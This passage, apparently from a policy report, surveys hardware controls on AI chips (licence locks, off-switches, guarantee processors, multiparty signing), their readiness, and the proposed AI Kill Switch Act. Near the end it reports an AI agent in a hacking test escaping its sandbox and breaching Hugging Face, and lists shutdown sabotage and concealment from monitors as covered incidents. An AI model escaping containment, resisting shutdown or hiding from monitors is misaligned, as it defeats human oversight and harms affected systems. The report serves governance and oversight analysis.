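Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, but it is unclear how much secure memory is free. Petrie guesses that it has tens or hundreds of unused bits, each a tiny fuse that the chip can blow only once. If each licence used up one fuse, 60 spare fuses would last five years with monthly licences but only two months with daily ones. A chip with too few fuses could use one-time numbers instead.

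The design is simple because the firmware does not have to detect what kind of work the chip is doing. Petrie thinks it would probably be easier to build than the cryptocurrency mining restriction that Nvidia put into some of its chips in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other work. But this simplicity also means that the switch depends on a few checks in one place, so an attacker who gets past them unlocks the whole chip.

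### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to remove that single point of failure. It spreads thousands of "security blocks" across the chip, each with its own random-number generator, signature check and counter. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Even 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

Each block controls a small operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. When the chip powers on, every block's counter is at zero and the operation does not work. The block generates a one-time number, and the chip passes it to the authority, usually through the owner. A valid reply raises the counter, and each use of the operation lowers it by one.

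If many blocks lack a licence, the chip's additions fail and its data goes to the wrong places, so the results are useless. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks separately, without damaging the working circuits beside them, whereas a single successful attack is usually enough to defeat a computer system's defences. Petrie would also mix several types of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography, so that a flaw in one type would not unlock the rest.

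The public key is part of the wiring, and the main type of block stores no secret. A thief who took the chip apart and read every circuit would learn nothing that helped to forge a licence. This is an advantage over location checks, which fail if someone extracts the chip's secret key.

The main inconvenience is the number of messages. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each and every block receives two licences a day, so the authority would have to issue two billion licences daily. Each chip would also have to send out one-time numbers with each request. These come to only about 10 kilobytes, but a secure data centre may not want random-looking numbers leaving the building, because they could conceal stolen information. The design also would not work with a one-way data diode.

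The blocks can firmly enforce a simple on-off rule, but they count operations regardless of purpose, so they cannot distinguish a prohibited training run from a weather forecast. Petrie suggests that later versions might permit only specific models or approved jobs.

### A supervisor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let authorities set more detailed rules. The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it in 2025. The earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently destroying the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

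In this design, a small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the data and instructions that pass in each direction. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both processors. If its sensors detect a break-in, it erases the secret keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. This self-destruct mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can use it as a remote kill switch.

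Because the guarantee processor monitors the work, it can enforce rules that a simple lock cannot. It could restrict which chips exchange data, or block a large training run unless the developer tested the model at regular intervals. It could also count the operations used to produce a whole model, and the compute receipts that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe come from this design.

Adding up operations across many chips can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each receipt list every chip's count separately. When a chip receives a list, it compares it with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip. For a cluster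 of a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

The method also makes it harder to restart a half-trained model as a "new" run. Before the chips could use any large amount of data from outside, an auditor would have to confirm where it came from, or a long delay would have to pass. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> by restarting.

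All this inspection takes computing power. The guarantee processor would have to encrypt the traffic between chips to keep others from reading or altering it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that for an H100 using its fastest links, this encryption would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and special circuits could do it more efficiently. They would also like the guarantee processor to recheck samples of the chip's calculations, which would require about 1/192 of the computing power of a recent Nvidia chip. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor.

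### Using the counters that chips already have

The cheapest way to meter compute is to reuse the performance counters in existing chips. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts its operations, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power use. A manufacturer could add logic that compares one of these counts with the maximum set by a licence.

Engineers designed the counters to help programmers find faults, not to withstand a dishonest owner, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an attacker. A switch that uses counters also needs a signature check and a way to halt the chip.

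| Design | Where the check happens | What it can enforce | What an attacker has to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | In the chip's existing security firmware | On or off, after a set number of cycles | One set of checks |
| Embedded off-switches | In thousands of circuits across the chip | On or off, after a set number of operations | Most of the blocks, one by one |
| FlexHEG | In a separate processor inside an enclosure | Detailed rules about training runs, clusters and models | The enclosure or the processor |
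| Existing counters | In the chip's own measuring circuits | A limit on operations, traffic or energy, once someone adds a lock | The firmware that reads the counters |

Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for verifying international agreements. That seems sensible, because the two uses need very different levels of security. The designs can also be combined. Firmware could come first, since Petrie's licences would have the same format on later hardware. Embedded blocks could back up a guarantee processor by shutting down the chip if someone removed the processor. No design is ready for large-scale use against a determined attacker.

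### Requiring several signatures

With a single signing key, whoever holds it controls the chips. Multiparty control divides that power by requiring signatures from at least *k* of *n* keyholders. The chip stores the public keys of all *n*. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for the check, which they wrote for firmware updates but which would work for licences too:

1. Calculate a "hash" of the file, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file.
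2. Take the next signature and skip it if the signer is not on the approved list.
3. Skip it as well if that signer has already counted once.
4. Check the signature against the hash and the signer's public key, and count it if it fits.
5. Accept the file as soon as the count reaches *k*. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

The choice of *k* determines how many keyholders can stop the chips by refusing to sign:

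keyholders needed to block a licence = *n* − *k* + 1

| Signatures required | Who can license a chip | Who can block a licence | Keys a thief would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Any one keyholder | Only all five together | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | Only all five together | Any one | 5 |

Requiring every keyholder to sign protects best against theft and secret deals, but one missing signature then blocks new licences. If each of five keyholders were unreachable on one day in a hundred, at random, a five-of-five rule would block new licences on about 18 days a year, compared with about one day in 270 years under a three-of-five rule. Petrie mentions two-thirds of the approved regulators as a possible rule. With nine regulators, six would have to sign, so any four could block a licence by refusing.

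Sastry and colleagues describe these signatures as digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large amounts of compute, and warn that every party with a veto could gain enormous power over technical progress. The value of *k* can differ between decisions. Petrie and Aarne suggest, for example, that replacing the whole system might require a larger majority than adjusting one number within an agreed range. An update could also change the list of keyholders, so the rule for approving such a change probably matters most.

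Approving a particular training run is harder than licensing a chip for a month. The keyholders would sign a hash of the planned program, and the hardware would have to confirm that it is running that program. A guarantee processor might do that, but a simple cycle counter could not. The developer might also have to convince the keyholders that the run is acceptable without revealing its secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ansari reports that no prototype of multiparty control exists, and that designers still have to decide what happens when a keyholder doesn't respond.

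Rival countries might not trust the hardware that checks the signatures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests placing two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc. Both would perform the same checks, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden back door in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. However, a fault in either processor, or a deliberate mismatch, could shut the device down. The blocs would also need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps made by putting one enclosure inside another.

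### One lock, many rules

The same lock can serve very different purposes, because the authority decides when to sign:

| Purpose | When the authority issues a licence | What the hardware has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Export rule | When the owner is allowed to have the chip and the chip is in an approved place | Check the licence and answer a location check |
| Cap on a company or country | Until the allowances add up to the limit | Count operations |
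| Cap on one training run | When the planned run is below the limit | Trace operations from chip to chip |
| Approval of large runs | When *k* of *n* keyholders approve a particular run | Recognise the approved program |
| Compulsory security update | When the owner is otherwise entitled to one, with a minimum firmware version written into the licence | Compare the version numbers |
| Emergency stop | Never, until the emergency is over | Check the licence |

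To enforce an export rule, the regulator would stop renewing the licence of any chip that failed a location check or went missing in an inspection. Smugglers could still move the chip, but it would stop working when its licence ran out. This would add the enforcement that tagging lacks. It would not stop remote rental unless the regulator also made renewal depend on who the customers were.

A cap on a country is also simple to run. To limit a country to 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year, the authority could issue a million licences of 10<sup>21</sup> operations each. Together they would keep about 82,000 H100s busy all year at the speed in the example. The authority would not need to know what the chips were doing.

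Enforcing a cap on a single training run requires more information, since a developer can split a large run among chips that each stay within their allowance. The regulator would have to ask, before each renewal, what the chips had been used for, or rely on hardware that could trace the operations.

An emergency stop needs the least from the hardware, since the authority only has to stop signing licences. But two rival governments using one would each want proof that the other had not secretly licensed its own chips. Proving that no licence was issued is much harder than proving that one was. According to Petrie and Aarne, proving that a keyholder had not signed something would probably take evidence from every device that contained the secret key. If every licence needed both governments' signatures, neither could license its chips without the other's knowledge.

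## Could these controls be built in time, and would they hold?

Most chip switches, and the caps that would be built into chips, exist only as designs. Ansari's April 2026 review has the fullest comparison of how close they are to working. It rates 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, of which seven monitor how people use compute, six verify what people say about their use, and seven enforce rules.

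### How ready is each mechanism?

Ansari gathered hardware proposals from policy papers published since 2022, merged those that overlapped, and compared them with engineering research on chip security and supply chains. Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-level scale, adapted from the scales engineers use for technology readiness. A mechanism is rated "currently deployable" if a working prototype or production system exists, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it has no clear path to a working version. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

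| Type | Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Analysis of trade data | Currently deployable |
| Tracking | On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Tracking | Chip registry | Near-term |
| Tracking | Location checks by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Tracking | Location checks in hardware that strongly resists tampering | Requires R&D |
| Cap | Limits on cluster size, imposed outside the chip | Near-term |
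| Cap | Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Cap | Networking limits built into the chip | Speculative |
| Switch | Off-switches in hardware | Requires R&D |
| Switch | Remote slowdown or shutdown | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Switch | Multiparty control | Speculative |

Tracking is clearly ahead of compute caps and remote switches. The rating for software location checks may be slightly too cautious, given Nvidia's private remarks to Representative Foster, which Newsroom America relayed.

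Ansari's rating for off-switches is probably too pessimistic for the simplest kind. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that a licence check in firmware would take about three months to demonstrate and six months to make more robust. The rating rests mainly on Petrie's later design, which has thousands of locks in the circuits. But Petrie made the firmware estimate without access to the chipmakers' private documentation, and a working lock might not withstand attack.

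Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and governments can already restrict chipmaking equipment. The other four mechanisms at the core of Ansari's treaty system require R&D: counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, FlexHEG processors and hardware off-switches. A government can manage without these four at home because it can order its own cloud companies to hand over their records. A treaty between rivals has to rely more on the hardware because neither government can give that order to the other's companies.

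These are Ansari's own ratings of published work, and no panel of experts checked them. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The ratings also leave out what the mechanisms would cost. Any single rating could easily be a level too high or too low, but the general order is more reliable. Export controls and cloud restrictions are already in use, but as of April 2026 nobody had built and tested either Petrie's security blocks or a FlexHEG processor.

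### How long would it take?

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make on-chip locks secure enough. Most of the work would go into physical protection, since current chips already have many of the other parts. According to Ansari, the CNAS researchers expected the new chips to take another four years to become widespread. That makes five and a half to eight years in total. If the companies started in December 2026, locked chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

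Ansari worries that these controls may come too late. Governments can require a lock in every advanced chip only while a few companies in a few countries make all of those chips. Ansari suggests this leverage could fade by about 2032 if China's chip industry and distributed training advance quickly, or by about 2036 if they advance slowly. Even the fastest timetable for the controls would finish in about 2032. The 2032 and 2036 estimates for the loss of leverage are rough judgements, and Ansari's sources disagree about China. One describes its chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, while another reports Chinese chips close to recent Western designs.

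Hardware locks must be added early in a chip's design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI systems, advises organisations to approach chip designers during architecture planning, because security features take years to develop.

Replacement could take less than four years if measured by computing power instead of the number of chips. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip had a lock, the older chips would provide about 38% of the total after one year, 15% after two and 2% after four.

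Factories keep making chips without the lock while engineers develop it. At the same growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock of unlocked chips would grow about fourfold in 18 months and about 46-fold in four years. Growth may well slow before then, but delay at the start probably matters more than slow replacement afterwards.

CNAS therefore wants governments to require the hardware early and decide later whether to use it. It recommended an executive order to start the work. Ansari would fund the research first, and warns against laws that treat unfinished mechanisms as if they already existed, because nobody could enforce such laws. A government could do both by paying for prototypes now and setting a deadline for including the hardware in new chips only after independent testers had tried to break the prototypes.

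### Chips already in use

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A lock built into the circuits cannot control these chips, because nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. At the speed used in the earlier examples, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would use about 300,000 H100s for 90 days. Those chips would provide only 2% of the computing power that existed in January 2026.

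A firmware update could add a lock to some existing AI chips, probably including the H100, which appears to have the security features that Petrie's firmware design needs. Public information about other AI chips is limited, and older ones may lack those features.

The owner would still have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require this by law, or make it a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases. Manufacturers could also make it a condition of the warranty. The chip could then send a signed report showing that it had the new firmware and could no longer run the old version.

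These incentives would work on a company that expects to buy more chips, but they would do little to persuade someone in China who bought smuggled chips and has no warranty to lose. The update would therefore mainly lock the chips of owners who were already willing to cooperate. CNAS proposes putting early firmware locks on chips bound for countries where smuggling is likely, which is a better use because the lock would be in place before a smuggler gets the chip.

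Governments would have to find the remaining chips and bring them into monitored buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that external sensors measuring power use and network traffic might verify what older chips are doing, though it is unclear whether this would work in every case. If it failed, inspectors could cut the electricity to the whole building, which is crude but works on any chip.

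Finding the chips is the harder part. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Knowing a chip's owner also does not reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, but it was looking only for large data centres.

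Satellites can reliably spot a site that draws more than 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s), but may miss smaller ones. To hide a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, a developer would have to spread it over about 30 sites just below that threshold, which would be difficult today. But one such site could exceed the MIRI treaty's much lower limit within days. Unlocked chips are therefore a much bigger problem for a low cap than for one near the frontier.

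### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

A tamper-proof lock keeps working whatever the owner does to it. A tamper-evident lock may fail, but the attack leaves marks that an inspector can find, as with a broken seal on a medicine bottle. Researchers disagree about which one governments need.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) calls for open-source devices that anyone can audit and that resist tampering even by states. Ansari sets a lower standard, under which devices only need to show evidence of tampering, and compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency cannot physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material, but it can make it hard to do so secretly.

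Today's chips meet neither standard. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the chips' security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also notes that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

How much protection a lock needs depends on who wants to break it:

| Adversary | Likely approach | What the lock has to achieve |
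|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding fees or reports | Looks for weaknesses in the software | Make cheating cost more than obeying |
| A criminal group or other well-funded private organisation | Also attacks some chips physically | Make cheating cost more than obeying, even with specialist equipment |
| A state | Attacks chips in advanced laboratories, or plants a flaw during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

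Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with the company. A state could probably defeat the lock on one chip, but repeating the delicate laboratory work on thousands would be too expensive to be worthwhile. The greater danger from a state is a hidden flaw that affects a whole production run. Petrie would look for such flaws by auditing the design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips.

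Petrie's 2025 design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend. Stopping a state that openly unlocks its chips is a more ambitious goal. The 10,000-chip threshold suits a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which that many H100s would take years to reach, but it is too high for the MIRI treaty, which limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s.

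Ansari doubts that Petrie's locks could be both so small and so secure. In bank cards and payment terminals, protection against physical attack takes considerable space and power, and a lock of 40,000 transistors has little room for it. FlexHEG could concentrate its defences in one enclosure, but its designers admit that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the chips. If an owner has altered 1% of a very large stock, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided they recognise the marks of tampering. Countries that had signed a treaty might allow such inspections, but smugglers would not, so marks on smuggled chips would go unseen.

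A switch meant to enforce export controls may therefore need stronger protection than one that supports a treaty with inspections. Yet CNAS presents export control as an especially promising early use. It proposes to handle this by starting in less hostile settings and allowing exports to riskier places only as the security improves. It also recommends a public prize for finding security weaknesses in today's AI chips, which would be a cheap way to learn how much their security needs to improve.

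### Two commercial locks

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what customers do with its chips. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards in bulk, the company began selling gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved their mining speed. The first version failed because Nvidia released drivers without the restriction, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Nvidia improved the limiter, but mining software later restored full speed on most of the cards.

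Fully unlocking Nvidia's GPU mining limiter took about a year, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers in October 2022, as KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported.

One group found a way round the limiter using software alone, so other owners only had to download its program. The episode also shows that a manufacturer can undo its own lock by mistake. A firmware licence could fail in either way, and a single faulty release could undermine it on every chip that accepts the release.

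The limiter's failure does not show that a simple licence check would fail as quickly. The limiter had to tell mining from games, which a simple licence check would not, so miners could look for ways to make mining look like gaming. Rules that allow inference but prohibit training are more like the limiter, because the hardware would again have to tell two kinds of work apart.

Intel On Demand is more like a chip licence. Intel sold some server processors with certain functions turned off, which customers could activate by paying once or according to use. The programme appears to be over. Intel archived the programme's public software on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have On Demand.

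Customers disliked paying extra for circuits already in the processors they had bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. It is unclear whether Intel's programme attracted many buyers.

Intel On Demand shows that a chipmaker can build licence checks into a processor and sell it commercially. The product has apparently ended, which suggests that customers will not choose such a processor unless they gain something from it. This weakens RAND's use of Intel On Demand as a commercially viable model. The product is also poor evidence about security, because the licences covered optional extras and the rest of the processor worked without them. Customers therefore had much less reason to attack the lock than the owner of a disabled AI chip would have.

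### The switch as a target

A chip switch also creates a new way to attack the people who rely on the chips. Anderson and Fuloria (2010), in *Who controls the off switch?*, studied the same problem in smart electricity meters. Energy companies in Europe and North America were about to install hundreds of millions of these meters, each with a remote off switch. The switch was mainly meant to let companies move customers with unpaid bills to prepayment without a home visit.

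Anderson and Fuloria warned of a worst case in which an attacker could take over the central control system, cut off power to tens of millions of homes and lock the energy company out of its own meters. Electricians would then have to restore power house by house, and replacing the meters would take years. The attacker could be a hostile state, a terrorist group, a criminal demanding a ransom or an angry former employee.

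An error could do the same damage. Anderson and Fuloria point out that an internet provider can repair 100 routers after a faulty update, but a fault in 8 million meters would be a catastrophe. AI chips should be easier to restore, since thousands sit in one building with technicians nearby. But an update might not be able to correct a mistake in a lock built into the circuits. Petrie, who accepts that such flaws could block lawful use, would rely on the testing methods that chip designers already use for other circuits.

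An attacker could also destroy the licensing authority's keys, which would stop every chip, or steal them. A thief could then license any chip, which would make the switch useless. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would affect only part of the stock.

Anderson and Fuloria discuss several safeguards for meters. Most have an equivalent for AI chips, but each has a cost:

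| Safeguard for meters | Equivalent for AI chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties must approve a change of control | Several keyholders must sign each licence | Some keyholders may refuse or be unreachable |
| A backup key stays offline in a vault | The authority keeps a second signing key | Someone has to guard the second key and decide when to use it |
| Equipment limits how many meters can change hands in a day | 30-day licences expire on different dates, so about 3% of chips run out each day | A full emergency stop takes up to 30 days |
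| Customers get 14 days' notice before a switch to prepayment | Owners get 14 days to challenge a shutdown | A dangerous training run can continue for two weeks |
| A button releases a small reserve of electricity | A chip can always run a small set of approved programs | Dishonest owners can use them too |

Safeguards that slow down an attacker also slow down a regulator. The delay matters little for meters, because an energy company can usually wait two weeks to deal with an unpaid bill. A government that wants to stop a dangerous training run may have only hours, but the faster a switch can stop every chip, the more damage it can do if someone misuses it.

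When electricity is scarce, Anderson and Fuloria would have the company raise a customer's price from 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour for two hours instead of cutting off the supply. A regulator could similarly fine a data centre that broke a rule instead of shutting down its chips. Fines would avoid many shutdowns, but if the chips had a switch, an attacker could still use it, even if the regulator never had.

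## Who would set the limits and hold the switch?

A cap or a switch can't determine what is dangerous, so someone has to choose the limit and decide when to withhold a chip's licence. Proposals often give both jobs to "a regulator" or "an international body", but the jobs involve four decisions, and an organisation that is good at one may be bad at another. The decisions are choosing the limit, changing it, judging whether someone has broken it, and acting on that judgement.

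### Four decisions, six candidates

| Candidate | Choosing the limit | Changing it | Judging a violation | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Knows the hardware, but sells more chips if the limit is high | Can issue new firmware quickly | Sees little of what customers run | Can stop signing licences, if the chips need them |
| Cloud company | Earns more if the limit is high | Can change its terms in a day | Has detailed records of each customer's use | Can cut off a customer in minutes, but only on its own chips |
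| National regulator | Can get a mandate from elected lawmakers | Quick by regulation, slow by statute | Can demand records and testimony | Can fine and give orders, but only where its law applies |
| Chip-exporting state | Can impose limits on foreigners who have no vote | Can change export rules quickly | Has intelligence agencies, but little access abroad | Can refuse new chips, but not recall old ones |
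| International body | Could represent many countries, after long negotiations | Needs its members to agree | Can send inspectors whom rivals both accept | Usually has to ask its members to act |
| Group of keyholders | Can agree on a number, but may deadlock | Needs enough signatures | Depends on evidence from others | Can stop chips by refusing to sign |

Choosing a limit means deciding how much risk to accept and how much progress to give up. Companies that sell or rent out chips are poor candidates to make that choice, because they could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on where the limit is set. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and more than a dozen other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards for advanced AI. The letter was about safety standards in general, but a compute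 limit would raise the same conflict of interest.

A numerical cap makes violations much easier to judge. A regulator who wants to stop a model because it is dangerous has to prove the danger, often to a court. With a cap, the regulator only has to show that the developer used too many operations. Another reason to rely on compute, according to Belfield, is that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. The drawback is that almost all the judgement goes into choosing the number, so the law prohibits harmless runs above the limit but not dangerous ones below it.

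The companies are much better placed to enforce limits and shutdowns than to decide on them. Cloud companies can already close accounts, and chipmakers that sign firmware could easily sign licences as well, though Nvidia objects to kill switches in principle. If a regulator gave the orders and the companies only carried them out, it could use their speed without giving them control over the rules.

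### How governments set a number, and lose it

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the model from theft. The developer may also argue to the Commission that the presumption is wrong. Belfield puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the threshold was close to the frontier when the EU negotiated the law in 2023. GPT-6 Astra used about 94 times as much.

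*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the threshold as 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, but the law counts total operations. Reaching that speed would take about ten billion H100s.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a "delegated act". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, so developers cannot avoid this classification just by staying under the threshold.

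The American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was easier to create and remove. President Biden's 2023 order set it without a vote in Congress and told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later. California still used the same number in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, and a federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

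People who agree that a compute threshold needs updating may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Belfield expects the reporting threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest models, while supporters of caps usually expect to lower the limit as algorithms improve. Both approaches make sense for their purposes. A rising threshold keeps paperwork down, but a capability that received close scrutiny one year might receive none a few years later.

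If a threshold is set in dollars, the amount of computing it allows rises as prices fall, without anyone deciding to raise it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before Congress, would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the speed in the worked example. If the price halved, the threshold would double to about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

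### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. It is the clearest attempt so far to give the US government legal power to shut down AI, but it concerns developers and their models, not chips.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover any company that offers a large enough AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from answering, cut off all or selected users, and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

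The department could give an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
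- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is especially broad, because AI systems often do things their developers did not intend, most of them trivial. The main restraint is that the department's response must be proportionate to the incident. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself lets the department give an order only after an incident, but the incident need not be catastrophic.

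The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto it. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Keeping the weights would let the company restart the model later. The department would check compliance through audits, data or inspections and report the order to Congress.

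A company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The higher figure comes to $7.3 billion a year, which would probably deter most companies, though perhaps not one that expected to win a race worth far more. The department would have to offer a hearing before imposing either penalty, and it could also ask the Attorney General to go to court.

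Within 48 hours, the company could petition the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

None of this requires a switch in a chip. The same chips could run another model a minute after a shutdown. The developer also cannot shut down copies of a model that someone has stolen or downloaded. A switch in the chips running those copies could stop them, but it would also stop everything else on those chips. The bill's closest provision to a compute cap directs the department to consider graduated responses, which could include reducing the compute that a company allocates to a model.

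### The incident behind the bill

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for anyone to download, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent ran on OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the incident happened during an internal test, which measured the models' hacking ability by prompting them to carry out advanced attacks. Lieu's office says the model escaped its testing sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from outside systems.

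Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but the bill might not have applied to it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

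The department could answer the first problem by arguing that the exemption ended when the agent escaped. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and an agent that has broken into another company is no longer in one. But a company facing a shutdown would dispute this, and lawmakers could settle the matter now by covering both models that companies use only internally and escapes from tests.

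The second case that Lieu's office cites shows that the government already has a crude way to stop a model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The case is a good argument for the bill's graduated responses, because an order aimed at some users cut off all of them.

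### Where the bill stands

The bill, now H.R. 9917, was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, when Democrats will have the House majority and Lieu will chair the House Democratic Caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. Lieu also plans to publish a wider bill on testing and disclosure before the end of 2026, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026).

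The idea has Republican support in the Senate as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. But senators of both parties expected no AI bill to move soon. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Public opinion is probably not the obstacle, since a poll cited by Lieu's office found that 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

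### Who has to prove what?

Several other proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ on who has to make the case and when.

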